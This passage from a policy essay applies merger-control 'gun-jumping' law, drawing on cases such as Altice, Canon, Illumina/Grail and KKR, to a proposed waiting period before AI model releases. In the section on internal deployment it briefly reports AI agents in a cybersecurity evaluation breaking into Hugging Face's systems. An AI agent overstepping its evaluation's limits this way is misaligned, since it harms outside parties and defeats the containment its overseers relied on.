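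Merger control exists to review who will control a company, which explains the ruling even though an irreversible step that drives away clients sounds more serious than a temporary veto over contracts. An authority could still have prohibited the Danish merger and left two separate firms, though one would have been worse off. If market effects were enough to count as closing early, merging companies could hardly announce a deal, since announcements often lead customers and staff to leave.

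Not every act of preparation is safe, though. The law firm Bird & Bird warns in *European Court of Justice clarifies that gun-jumping requires change of control* that a promise to cut existing ties could still be gun-jumping if it lets the buyer dictate how the target changes its business.

Altice later relied on the Danish ruling. The 2018 judgment excluded from the duty to wait steps that are "not necessary to achieve a change of control", as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb quotes it, because they have no direct functional link with the merger. Altice argued that its veto rights were unnecessary because it could have bought the shares without them. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the passage dealt with when separate transactions form a single merger. A step can contribute to a change of control even if the companies could have done without it.

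### A temporary owner and a halted oilfield

Canon bought Toshiba's medical business in two stages, with a specially created company briefly holding the voting shares. The deal tested what counts as closing early, because Canon argued in Europe that it had no control until it exercised its options, which it did only after filing.

The Commission fined Canon in 2019, and the General Court upheld the decision in 2022. Both treated the two stages as a single merger and the first stage as partly implementing it. The temporary owner had no real interest in the business and existed only to hold the shares until Canon could take them. Toshiba had given up the business for good, and Canon alone could decide who would eventually own it. KPMG Denmark's notice, by contrast, had transferred nothing to Ernst & Young.

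Canon therefore breached the standstill obligation even though it gave the medical business no instructions. The merger itself was not harmful, since the Commission cleared it without conditions.

An American case involves much cruder conduct. In July 2021, two oil producers under common management, XCL and Verdun, agreed to buy a third, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. The HSR Act forbids a buyer to acquire another company before the waiting period ends, and the US agencies treat taking operational control as a form of acquisition. According to the agencies' complaint, the buyers took control of important parts of EP's business as soon as the companies signed the agreement.

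XCL stopped EP's new drilling in Utah so that XCL could decide how to develop the sites. EP then ran short of oil for its customers when supply was scarce and prices were high. XCL also took part in managing EP's customer contracts and deliveries in Utah, while Verdun coordinated EP's prices in Texas. This lasted 94 days, until the companies changed the agreement and let EP run its own business again. They paid $5.6 million to settle the case in January 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations.

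On the facts alleged, this would easily fail the Ernst & Young test. It also shows that a reversible step can do harm, contrary to Altice's argument. The buyers could hand control of the drilling back to EP, but they could not supply the oil its customers had needed that summer. The FTC later required them to sell EP's whole Utah business as a condition of the merger, so the review concerned the market in which they had already interfered.

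### Vivendi's messages

In a case still open under these rules, the Commission suspects that Vivendi, a French group, influenced the publisher Lagardère's editorial line and its decisions about hiring and dismissing staff before its purchase of Lagardère was cleared. Vivendi notified the purchase in October 2022 and received conditional clearance on 9 June 2023.

The standstill continued after conditional clearance. Mondaq's *Procedural Themes In EU Merger Enforcement* explains that Vivendi had promised to sell a book publisher, Editis, and a magazine, Gala, and could not implement the merger until the Commission had approved the buyers. The last approval came in November 2023.

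The Commission opened its gun-jumping investigation in July 2023 and sent Vivendi its preliminary findings two years later. Mondaq's *Vivendi/Lagardère*, a legal commentary written after a court ruling in June 2026, says the Commission had yet to issue a final decision. The ruling dealt only with the Commission's demands for evidence. Vivendi (2026) stresses that the ruling imposed no sanction, and the company has said it will appeal.

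Those demands show how hard it is to prove informal influence. The Commission's request covered the messages of fifteen people, including some on private phones they had used for work at least once, and used about a hundred search terms. An AI authority might find early use of a model easier to prove than a conversation between executives, because a developer's servers can record who used the model, when and for what. That depends on the law requiring developers to keep the records.

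### Six possible closing dates for a model

An AI law would have to choose which step counts as closing. There are at least six candidates between the start of training and the publication of a model's weights (its parameters).

When training starts, the developer has spent money and reserved chips, but the model can't yet do anything useful, so an authority would have nothing to test. Stopping would delay the work and cost money, but would otherwise be easy to reverse. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, the 25-day run on 10,000 chips from the earlier example would cost $12 million, and leaving the same chips idle for a 30-day wait would cost $14.4 million. The developer might find other work for the chips, but a rule that can double the cost of a run needs a better justification than giving an authority time to review plans.

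A model becomes worth stealing some time before training ends. Some training methods also let it run software and use online tools, so it might cause damage during training. At the end of training, the developer can still delete the model if nobody has copied it, so this is a useful time for notice, and the authority can start its tests. A ban on finishing training would work poorly, though, because developers often keep adjusting a model for months, and a developer could keep calling a model unfinished while its staff used it every day.

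Internal deployment is the first step that looks much like Altice's conduct. A model used inside the company could introduce security flaws into the company's software or send commands to outside computers. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a developer can cause harm outside the company without releasing anything. The developer can switch the model off afterwards, as XCL could stop giving orders to EP, but can't easily remove everything the model has contributed to, especially if a successor has already learned from its work.

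Access for selected partners spreads the risk to other organisations. A partner might use the model carelessly, or one of its employees might misuse it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw access but can't take back information a partner has already obtained. Still, there is a strong argument for allowing partner access early, so that partners can repair their systems before criminals have a similar model. The voluntary US framework of June 2026 places its review before partners get access.

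Public release is the closest match to the closing of an ordinary merger. It has a date that outsiders can check, and it suddenly and greatly increases the number of people who could misuse the model or be harmed by it. A developer that offers the model through its own service can withdraw it, but this doesn't undo fraud or cyberattacks that have already happened, and rivals may have trained their own models on its answers. Withdrawal also becomes commercially harder once other businesses depend on the service.

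Publishing the weights is the first step that is necessarily irreversible. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on private hardware. Even a developer that deleted the file an hour later could not know how many copies remained, so a waiting period that began after publication would be useless.

None of these works as the closing date for every model. Public release is the easiest to enforce but comes too late to prevent harms from internal use, while the start of training is so early that the authority can only examine a plan. The rule has to define what a developer may do between those two points.

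### Preparing a model and using it

The Ernst & Young test can help if lawmakers replace "control of the target" with something that suits a model. Just as merging companies must still be separate when the authority decides, a model must still be contained when it is reviewed, so that the developer can hold it back and little else depends on it. Implementation would then mean any step that contributes to a lasting change in who can use the model or what it can affect.

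Buying chips, training the model, writing its documentation, negotiating with future customers and announcing the model would all be preparation, even if the announcement led customers to leave a rival. Giving the weights to a partner for unrestricted use would be implementation, as would using the model in the company's ordinary software development.

Altice's case suggests that early use of a model would count as closing early even if the developer promised to switch the model off after a month, because a temporary step can have lasting results. It would also count if it was unnecessary for the eventual release, so a developer could not excuse its sales staff for using an uncleared model by showing that the launch would have gone ahead without that use.

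Testing needs an exception, since a developer that isn't allowed to run its model can't find out whether it is dangerous. Merger law has a similar exception for clauses that protect the target's value, and Altice shows why it needs limits. An AI rule could allow tests by named staff, on isolated computers, with records of each use. The exception would no longer apply if the model started to produce code for the company's products.

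Isolation can fail, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and an evaluation can go wrong even when the developer intends only to run a test. A standstill obligation would not prevent this, because it would allow the developer to run the test. Security rules for training and testing would have to cover this risk, whether or not the model was waiting for clearance.

A developer might imitate Canon's scheme by transferring a model's weights to a friendly company before clearance, calling that company a partner, and letting it offer the model to the public. The law should treat the transfer and the launch as one operation. It should also cover transfers to a partner that only stores the weights in another country until the developer asks for them, if the transfer puts the weights beyond the authority's reach.

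Using an uncleared model to help train its successor should count as implementation if the successor keeps capabilities it gained that way, because the early use has then had a lasting effect. This should apply at least when the work goes beyond a controlled experiment. Otherwise a developer could skip the review of one model by moving quickly to the next. The case is difficult because a developer could argue that the training is just another stage of research, as KPMG Denmark's exit was just preparation for a merger.

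### What a 30-day wait would cost

A developer might expect a new model to bring in an extra $3 billion a year. A 30-day delay would postpone about $250 million of that revenue, and some of it would be lost if customers signed with a competitor in the meantime. Users would also wait a month for the benefits, which might include better medical research or fixes for software flaws.

These figures are too high if the wait overlaps with work the developer has to do anyway. Suppose it spends 45 days after training on safety tests, preparing servers and briefing customers. If it gives the authority a testable model on day 10, the 30-day wait ends on day 40 and doesn't delay the release. If it files on day 40, the release slips by 25 days. A predictable period therefore gives developers a reason to file early, as long as the version they submit is close to the one they release.

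Thirty days gives an authority only about 21 working days, fewer than the first phase of an EU merger review. Staff could run prepared tests for dangerous capabilities, check the developer's own results and ask about security. They could not reliably find every way a new model might fail, and a model that behaves well in a month of tests may behave differently with millions of users. But they could separate the models that look routine from those that need more work, as agencies do with mergers in the first 30 days under the HSR Act.

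The authority would then need something like a second request for cases that raise concerns. In merger control, this can extend a review from 30 days to most of a year. Such a delay would be the main drawback, because a model that waits a year may be obsolete. A fixed limit on the extension would reduce that risk, as would requiring the authority to end the wait early when it has no concerns.

Most updates would also have to be exempt. If a developer finds that its public model is giving users dangerous instructions, it should fix the fault the same day. Making every revised version wait 30 days would leave the faulty version in use. A new waiting period makes sense only when a change adds substantial capability or removes a safeguard that the authority relied on.

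Some emergencies will call for release before the standstill ends. If attackers already have a model that finds software flaws, defenders may need a comparable one at once. An AI law could copy Article 7(3) and let the authority lift the standstill for named partners, with conditions on what they may do. The developer would have to ask first and explain the urgency, which is much safer than letting it decide alone.

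When the wait ends should depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the American rule seems adequate, which lets the developer proceed when the waiting period expires unless the authority has acted. For published weights, the law should make the developer wait until the authority decides to clear the release, however long that takes. This is stricter than EU merger law, which presumes clearance and so would allow an irreversible release if a busy authority missed its deadline. Requiring a decision would put a heavier burden on open releases, which benefit researchers and small companies. But the authority could not correct a mistaken clearance by ordering the weights withdrawn, as it could with a hosted model.

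Developers' strongest complaint would be about competition. A company four months ahead of a rival keeps that lead if both must wait 30 days, but loses about a month of it if only the leader must wait. A general waiting period therefore harms a developer's position less than one might expect in such a fast market, but only if the law also applies to its foreign rivals.

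## Illumina and Grail: a record fine without jurisdiction

A company can break the duty to wait only if the authority has jurisdiction over its deal. In July 2023 the European Commission fined Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, €432 million for buying Grail before clearance. It was the Commission's largest gun-jumping fine, about three and a half times the one it had originally imposed on Altice. Less than fourteen months later, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal, so the fine never became final.

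Any compute threshold will miss some dangerous models, and an AI authority will want a way to reach them. The Commission wanted a similar power over mergers below the filing thresholds and tried to get it by reinterpreting an old provision.

### A company with no turnover

Grail develops blood tests that detect cancer early. When the companies announced the deal on 21 September 2020, Grail had no turnover in Europe or anywhere else, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). The deal therefore fell below the EU thresholds regardless of Illumina's size. It also fell below every national threshold, including those not based on turnover, according to *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* by Girardet, Saha and colleagues (2024) at the law firm Willkie. Illumina therefore did not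 notify any authority in Europe.

The $7.1 billion price was high enough to require an HSR filing regardless of the target's size, so the American agencies could review the deal in the ordinary way.

### Referrals from countries that could not review the deal

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets a national authority ask the Commission to review a merger that is below the EU thresholds. The merger must affect trade between member states and threaten to significantly affect competition in the country making the request. Before 2021, only authorities that could review the deal themselves or whose countries had no merger law made such requests.

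The Commission received a complaint about Grail in December 2020 and invited national authorities to refer the deal. France did so, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request. None of them could have reviewed the purchase under its own law. On 26 March 2021 the Commission published guidance explaining its new approach, and on 19 April it accepted all six requests.

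The guidance sensibly aimed to address "killer acquisitions", in which an established company buys a promising start-up before it can become a serious competitor. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright says the guidance explicitly targeted deals in the pharmaceutical and digital sectors. Grail was a good example of a target that turnover thresholds miss, but the Commission was concerned about Grail's rivals, which needed Illumina's sequencing machines to develop competing tests. The Commission thought the merger would stifle innovation in the new market for these tests.

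The Commission could have proposed new thresholds instead, but it was reluctant to reopen the regulation, which would probably have revived an argument about whether merger law should protect European champions. Article 22 was already in force and allowed referrals of "any" merger that met its conditions. The EU's General Court accepted this reading in July 2022.

### The European and American cases

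Illumina closed the purchase in August 2021, less than four weeks after the Commission opened an in-depth investigation. It was also fighting a separate case brought by the FTC.

| Date | In Europe | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2021 | Commission accepts six referrals | FTC sues to stop the deal |
| May 2021 | | FTC drops its request for a court injunction |
| July 2021 | Commission opens an in-depth investigation | |
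| August 2021 | Illumina closes the deal during the review | Illumina closes the deal during the FTC's case |
| July 2022 | General Court upholds the referrals | |
| September 2022 | Commission prohibits the merger | FTC's administrative judge rules for Illumina |
| April 2023 | | FTC's commissioners overrule the judge and order divestiture |
| July 2023 | Commission fines Illumina €432 million and Grail €1,000 | |
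| October 2023 | Commission orders Illumina to unwind the merger | |
| December 2023 | | Appeals court sends the FTC's order back; Illumina announces that it will give up Grail |
| June 2024 | Illumina spins off Grail | Illumina spins off Grail |
| September 2024 | Court of Justice annuls the referral decisions; Commission withdraws its later decisions | |

The FTC dropped its request for an injunction because the European standstill already seemed to prevent the companies from closing. Illumina closed anyway, leaving the FTC to try to undo a completed merger, which the HSR Act was supposed to make unnecessary. The Court of Justice later held that the standstill had never applied.

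Unlike El Paso's rival, Grail was still a working company when Illumina spun it off. The Commission had ordered interim measures in October 2021 to keep the two companies separate.

Illumina spun off Grail under pressure from both the American and European authorities, though Girardet and colleagues attribute the spin-off only to the European prohibition. In December 2023 the US appeals court found substantial evidence that the merger was anticompetitive, but held that the FTC had been too strict in judging Illumina's promise to keep supplying Grail's rivals. Illumina could have continued the fight in the United States but decided within days not to. The later European judgment therefore does not show that Illumina would have kept Grail without the European prohibition.

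Illumina spun off Grail about ten weeks before that judgment. It had lost billions of dollars on its investment by then, and winning in court did not give it Grail back. A standstill prevents companies from taking irreversible steps before a review, but an authority without jurisdiction can also cause losses that a court cannot reverse.

### Why the Court rejected the referrals

The Commission's lawyers argued that the wording of Article 22 was clear. The Court of Justice thought the wording alone could not settle precisely which mergers below the EU thresholds the Commission could review (see the passage quoted in ICC Sweden's *Illumina judgment and implications*, 2024). So it looked at the provision's history, context and purpose.

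Article 22 was drafted to help countries without a merger law, such as the Netherlands at the time, and to let one authority handle a deal that several countries could otherwise review separately. Neither purpose required a country to refer a deal that its own merger law did not cover, and nothing in the drafting history described the article as a "corrective mechanism" for important deals that the thresholds missed. The regulation also contained a simplified procedure for changing the thresholds, so the EU could lawfully fix them if they no longer worked.

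The Court's other main reason was legal certainty. It said companies "must be able easily to determine" whether a deal needs review, by which authority and under what procedure. The Commission had suggested that companies could informally tell each national authority about their plans. Illumina would then have had to brief more than two dozen authorities about a business with no sales, and the Court held that this would undermine legal certainty and the regulation's effectiveness.

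The Court's concern is more persuasive because the guidance appeared six months after the companies announced their deal, too late for them to consider it before signing. But the Court decided only that the EU's legislators, not the Commission, had to close the gap in the thresholds. It did not find that the deal was harmless or that the thresholds were adequate.

On 6 September 2024 the Commission withdrew the prohibition, the interim measures, the order to unwind the merger and the fines. EU Reporter's *Commission withdraws several decisions in the Illumina/GRAIL case* lists the withdrawn decisions by date. The Commission's review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection also ended, because the judgment led the countries that had requested the review to withdraw their requests.

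### Call-in powers

Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden have given their own authorities call-in powers, which let them review deals below the filing threshold. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, responded to the judgment by saying that the Commission would keep accepting referrals from countries with jurisdiction under national rules, according to TipRanks' *EU says Court of Justice judgment annuls decision to probe Illumina deal*. A country that calls in a deal and then refers it would seem to have that jurisdiction.

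These laws usually combine a low financial threshold with a judgment about competition. Denmark's authority can act if the companies have a combined Danish turnover of at least 50 million kroner and the merger risks significantly impeding competition, according to Chambers' *Small Fish, Tight Net*. In Italy, one way to meet the financial condition is a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Italian Competition Authority Refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai Acquisition* (2024). The Italian authority must also identify concrete risks to competition, and it cannot call in a deal more than six months after closing.

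The Dutch lower house approved a similar power on 22 September 2026, and the bill is now before the Senate. According to National Law Review's *Dutch House of Representatives Approves Proposed ACM Merger Control Call-In Power*, the authority could probably review a deal if at least one company had about €50 million in Dutch turnover. It would have four weeks to act from the earliest of the public announcement, the day it learned of the plan, and six months after the agreement took effect.

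The Netherlands also expects to raise its ordinary filing threshold from €30 million to €75 million in turnover for each of at least two companies. According to Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026), France raised its thresholds on 1 September 2026, which should exempt 20% to 30% of the deals that previously needed a filing, and its authority wants a call-in power too. This is a reasonable trade-off, in which fewer companies have to file routine deals but those buying an unusually important small business face more uncertainty.

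Authorities have not used these powers often. National Law Review counts about ten cases a year in Italy since Italy's regime began in 2022. But the powers also affect companies that are never called in, because their lawyers must now consider whether a deal might attract attention. In June 2026 the EU's 27 national authorities and the Commission's competition department published a joint statement supporting call-in powers, according to CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms*. The statement shows that support among the authorities is wide, but they have an interest in having these powers.

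### Towercast and review after closing

Authorities can also use the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. TDF, the dominant provider of television transmission in France, bought a smaller rival in 2016 in a deal below all the merger thresholds. Another competitor, Towercast, complained. In March 2023 the Court of Justice held in case C-449/21 that an authority could examine such a purchase as a possible abuse, even after the deal had closed.

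Under Towercast, the authority must show that the buyer was already dominant and that the purchase substantially impeded competition. Growth by a dominant company is not enough. This makes Towercast a narrow remedy, and Norton Rose Fulbright doubts that authorities could use it on a large scale because such cases are complex and slow. Legal 500 reports that the French, Belgian, Swedish and Dutch authorities have all recently examined deals on this basis.

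A Towercast case involves no filing and no waiting period, so the company cannot be guilty of gun-jumping. The authority has to prove harm when the businesses may already have combined, much as American authorities did before 1976. The French authority argues that a targeted call-in power would give companies more certainty than Towercast does. It would at least let the authority review a deal before closing.

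### Nvidia's challenge over Run:ai

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai is testing whether a national call-in power can support a referral to the Commission. Run:ai was an Israeli start-up with negligible revenue whose software shares out AI chips among computing jobs. Italy called in the deal and asked the Commission to review it, and the Commission agreed on 31 October 2024, less than two months after the Illumina judgment. It cleared the purchase without conditions on 20 December.

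Nvidia sued anyway. In its application, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025), it argues that the Commission relied on Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" and so breached the Illumina judgment. It also claims that Italy made its request too late. Article 22 gives a country 15 working days to make a request, counted from the deal's notification or, if none is required, from the day the deal is made known to it. Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR* says a deal is made known only when the companies actively send the country the information, so the 15 days do not start if they stay silent.

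Nvidia has a point about foreseeability. A company can look up Italy's €5 billion threshold, but it cannot predict whether officials will see a concrete risk to competition. Still, the Italian rule gives more warning than Illumina had, because a company of Nvidia's size can learn from the statute that Italy might call in its deal and when that risk ends.

The General Court heard the Nvidia case on 11 and 12 March 2026. The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the Italian call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The question matters because the outcome in Illumina depended on whether the referring countries had jurisdiction under their own law, and Italy did have jurisdiction if its call-in was valid.

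The ruling was still pending on 18 June, when a senior Irish official warned that a Commission defeat would be a "huge headache" (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Several countries might then have to review the same deal at different times. National call-in powers would survive, since Nvidia is challenging the referral to Brussels. The Commission has been cautious in the meantime. Weil's *Catch Me If You Can Part II* reports that about 18 months after the Run:ai referral, the Commission had not accepted another referral based on a call-in power.

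### Whether the AI Act avoids the problem

The Commission's power to designate systemic-risk models below the compute threshold avoids the central defect in Illumina. The EU AI Act gives the Commission this power directly, so it does not need a referral from a country that lacks the power itself. A developer could still argue that the Commission had misjudged its model, but would struggle to argue that the Commission lacked authority to classify models below the threshold.

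The Act does less well on foreseeability. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation without assigning them weights. One criterion is fairly precise, since a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of the earlier 110-billion-parameter model, which falls just below the compute threshold, can count its business users but can't easily predict how the Commission would weigh them against the quality of the training data or the model's test results. The Act also sets no date after which the developer can assume that the Commission will not designate the model.

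This uncertainty is easier to defend than the one Illumina faced, because the consequences are milder. Designation brings duties to assess and reduce risks from then on, but it does not make an earlier release unlawful. The Commission's acceptance of the Grail referrals supposedly made closing the deal unlawful.

However, the duty to notify depends on a model's capabilities, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption about them. Read literally, the Act might require a developer to notify the Commission of a model below the threshold if it matches the best ones. If the Commission fined the developer of the 110-billion-parameter model for failing to do so, the developer would say that it could not easily determine whether it had to notify, and Illumina would be a useful precedent. The Commission could reply that this duty, unlike the one in Illumina, is in the legislation. It could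 avoid the dispute by fining developers for missed notifications only above the numerical threshold and using designation below it.

### A call-in power for AI models

If lawmakers add a waiting period to AI notification, an authority could delay a model's release by calling it in, so vague criteria would do much more harm. The statute should then say which models the authority can call in, on what evidence and for how long.

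An AI law could adapt the Italian rule by allowing a call-in if the developer spends more than a set amount on AI each year and the authority has concrete evidence of a dangerous capability, such as a result in a published test. With the spending condition, most small developers would know they were exempt. But it would also exclude a small developer with a dangerous model, so lawmakers might waive it for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

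A time limit is harder to design for models than for mergers. Users may find ways to improve a model after release, for instance by letting it reason for longer, so an authority that finds no danger in March may have good reason to change its view by June. The time limit should therefore apply to the authority's power to delay or punish a release, but the authority should still be able to impose duties for the future if new evidence appears.

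Suppose the developer of the 110-billion-parameter model sends the authority a short voluntary notice on 1 March, and the law copies the Dutch limit of four weeks. If the authority has not called in the model by 29 March, the developer can release it without risking a fine for releasing it too early. The developer releases it in April, and in June researchers show that the model can help attack power grids. The authority can now require new safeguards, but it cannot penalise the developer for the release. Developers that want certainty would have a reason to send the notice, as merging companies do under Article 22.

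The authority also has to know that a model exists. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to inform the Commission of planned deals in the digital sector, including small ones. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that this requirement loses much of its value if neither the Commission nor any member state can review the deals. A similar duty for large AI developers to list their smaller models would help only if the authority could act on the list, and a call-in power would be hard to use without it.

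Courts would also need to settle disputes about jurisdiction much faster. Illumina did not get a final answer until more than three years after the Commission accepted the referrals. After a similar delay, an AI developer that obeyed the order to wait would have an obsolete model, and one that ignored it might have published the weights long before anyone knew whether it was allowed to.

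## How the fines are set and whether they deter

Illumina bought Grail while American and European authorities were still trying to stop the deal, knowing it might be fined. When a company foresees a fine and goes ahead anyway, the fine is too small, too unlikely or both to deter it. The maximum fine under American merger law depends on how many days the violation lasts, while the maximum under European law depends on the company's size.

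### Counting days or counting turnover

The HSR Act originally allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 a day. Inflation adjustments have raised that to $53,088 a day for each violation, according to two law-firm notes from autumn 2026, Nixon Peabody's *Private equity firm KKR to pay 250m for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026) and Cooley's *DOJ Announces 'Historic' $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). A company that closes a deal 30 days before its waiting period ends therefore risks at most:

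30 × $53,088 = $1,592,640

The fine does not depend on the size of the deal. A month of violation adds about $1.6 million, which is 1.2% of the price of a deal just above the $133.9 million filing threshold but only 0.02% of the price of a $6.9 billion one. The penalty becomes serious mainly when a violation lasts a long time, since a company that never files accrues about $19 million in fines a year.

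The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for each infringement, so a company that fails to notify a merger and also completes it before clearance could in theory be fined up to 20%. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, but it has no published formula for turning those factors into an amount. At the American daily rate, a single violation would have to last 103 years before the penalty reached 10% of a $20 billion turnover.

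An American company can calculate its maximum penalty exactly, which makes it easy to treat the penalty as a cost of doing business. The European maximum is much harder to budget for. The drawback of the European approach is that the Commission has to justify each amount it chooses, and it did so badly in Altice's case.

### How the courts adjusted Altice's fine

The Commission imposed two fines on Altice for taking control of PT Portugal before clearance, one for each duty it had broken. The courts then reduced one of them twice.

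| Decision | Failing to notify | Acting before clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2018 | €62.25 million | €62.25 million | €124.5 million |
| General Court, 2021 | €56.025 million | €62.25 million | €118.275 million |
| Court of Justice, 2023 | €52.9125 million | €62.25 million | €115.1625 million |

The General Court cut Altice's notification fine by 10% because the company had approached the Commission early. The Court of Justice cut it again because the Commission had not justified equal fines for a momentary breach and a continuing one. It set the new fine itself, at 85% of the original.

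Altice paid about €7.4 billion for PT Portugal, and its final fines totaled 1.6% of that price. Five years of litigation reduced the fines by €9.3 million, or 7.5%. Altice had influence over PT Portugal for 132 days before clearance. At today's American daily rate, the fine for that period would be at most $7 million per violation.

### Sixteen deals by KKR

The largest American case is about what companies put in their filings. KKR is a private equity firm that buys companies with investors' money and sells them later. It had to make more than 100 merger filings between 2021 and early 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), the complaint that opened the case on 14 January 2025. The government alleged that KKR broke the HSR Act in at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. These deals were worth more than $24.7 billion in total, according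 to a Bloomberg count in Claims Journal's *KKR to Pay $250 Million to Resolve DOJ Merger Filing Lawsuit* (2026).

The government counted eight deals in which KKR altered documents before filing them, ten in which it left documents out, and two in which it did not file at all. Some of the 16 deals belong to more than one group.

Most of the allegations concern Item 4 documents. These are studies and reports, prepared for a company's officers or directors, that discuss how a deal would affect competition, market shares or growth. They are valuable to the agencies because the company wrote them to make a business decision, not to persuade a regulator.

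In March 2022 KKR tried to buy TalentNeuron, which analyses labour-market data, for $300 million. KKR had already created TalentNeuron's most significant competitor through earlier purchases. Its filing included only two Item 4 documents. After the Justice Department pointed out how few that was, KKR refiled in April with two more, including a report to its investment committee on the benefits of merging the two businesses. The government says the committee saw this report on the day of the original filing, just before one of its members certified the filing was complete. KKR produced three more missing documents in response to a subpoena, and partly blamed its outside lawyers. It abandoned the deal during the investigation.

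In another deal, a KKR partner circled the "Competitive Behavior" section of a chart and noted it needed revision "for HSR purposes". A colleague deleted the whole section before KKR filed the document, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues KKR for Serial Violations of Federal Premerger Review Law*. One of the two deals KKR allegedly never filed was worth $6.9 billion, and the other was worth between $376 million and $919 million.

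The Justice Department put the maximum penalty at more than $650 million. At the rate then in force, $51,744 a day, this implies over 12,500 days of violation, an average of more than two years per deal. The count is high because the government considers a company that closes after an incomplete filing to be still in violation years later.

KKR denied breaking the law and sued the government the same week. In its *Complaint* (2025), KKR called the errors trivial and said that none had interfered with a review. It said that only two of the deals involved any overlap between competitors, and that it had pointed out both in its filings. It also quoted the FTC's admission that the rule on Item 4 documents "can be confusing", and complained that the government's reading would let penalties run forever. It asked the court to declare the agencies' interpretation unconstitutionally vague and the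 fines excessive. Law360's *United States Of America v. KKR & Co. Inc. et al* reports that a private equity trade group supported KKR's request to dismiss the government's case, arguing that enforcers were inventing a requirement for "perfect" filings.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit. KKR's example is that companies may remove irrelevant passages from board minutes but not from other documents, and the FTC has not explained the difference. But an unclear rule about drafts and minutes would not explain why someone deleted a section on competitive behaviour, or why nobody filed for a $6.9 billion purchase.

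### The $250 million settlement

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department announced that KKR had agreed to pay $250 million. This is more than 20 times any earlier HSR penalty, 38% or less of the maximum, and 1% of the combined value of the deals. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that the department accepted less than the maximum because KKR was willing to settle and had already adopted a stricter compliance programme.

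KKR admitted nothing, and no court decided whether the rules were too vague or the penalty too large. The law firm Wachtell Lipton notes that neither agency has claimed that any of the deals lessened competition or otherwise broke antitrust law. The Justice Department did say in 2025 that KKR had obscured the threat some deals posed to competition. That allegation concerned what the department's staff could see when they reviewed the deals, and the department never asked the court to find the deals unlawful.

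The settlement also ended a criminal investigation into KKR's filings. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order* (2026), the government gives up its claims over every HSR filing that KKR and its companies made, or should have made, before the lawsuit, which means KKR's $250 million also protects it from penalties for violations beyond the 16 deals. The government had said that the 16 violations might understate the problem.

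The lawsuit does not seem to have increased the settlement amount. Claims Journal cites a Bloomberg report that the two sides had tentatively agreed on about $250 million shortly before the 2024 election but never completed the deal.

The settlement was still not final in early December. Nixon Peabody reports that the court approved the stipulation on 28 August, but the final judgment must follow a 60-day public comment period. KKR must pay within 30 days of that judgment, according to *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). On 2 December the court was asking for more details about the settlement (Perlman, *Judge Needs More Info On DOJ's $250M HSR Deal With KKR*, 2026).

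### When somebody else pays

The court asked its questions after KKR said the penalty would have no financial impact on it. KKR's outside law firms will reimburse it in full, according to a spokesperson quoted in White & Case's *HSR compliance* (2026). The Justice Department has formally defended the settlement, and its position is summarized in the headline of Barbarino (2026), *DOJ Says KKR's $250M Deal Will Deter HSR Violations*.

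The department could be partly right even if KKR pays nothing, because law firms that have just lost $250 million will check their clients' filings more carefully. Other clients may also find that their own lawyers refuse to cover such a loss. But the government alleges that a KKR executive told a colleague not to send certain documents to the firm's outside antitrust lawyers. A law firm can't file a document that its client has hidden from it, so in a case like that the fine would fall on the wrong party.

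A record fine therefore might not change the behaviour of the company that incurred it. An AI law could forbid developers to recover fines from insurers or advisers, at least for deliberate violations. British financial regulation already prohibits firms from insuring themselves against their regulator's fines.

### False information in Europe

In Europe the maximum fine for supplying incorrect or misleading information is 1% of turnover, a tenth of the maximum for a missed notification. The Commission has fined two very large companies under this rule.

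Facebook told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with those of WhatsApp, which it was about to buy. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 for two infringements, one in the notification form and one in a reply to the Commission's questions. The merger clearance stood, because the Commission had already considered what would happen if Facebook did match the accounts.

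General Electric notified the Commission in January 2017 of its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades. It said it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing one. A third party told the Commission that General Electric was already offering customers a much larger model. General Electric withdrew its notification, filed again with the correct information and got clearance in March. The Commission still fined it €52 million in 2019, partly because the missing facts also mattered to the Commission's review of a merger between two competing turbine makers.

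Both fines were well below the ceiling. Facebook's was roughly 0.4% of its annual revenue, and General Electric's about 0.05%.

Because the maximum fine is 1% for a misleading filing and 10% for a missing one, a company with something to hide has a reason to file and leave it out. US law avoids this problem by applying the same daily rate to both violations, and the EU AI Act avoids it by setting a single ceiling. Equal penalties are better for AI, because an authority that relies on developers' own figures for training compute can do little with false ones.

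### When a fine is large enough

Economists have a simple condition for deterrence, usually credited to Gary Becker:

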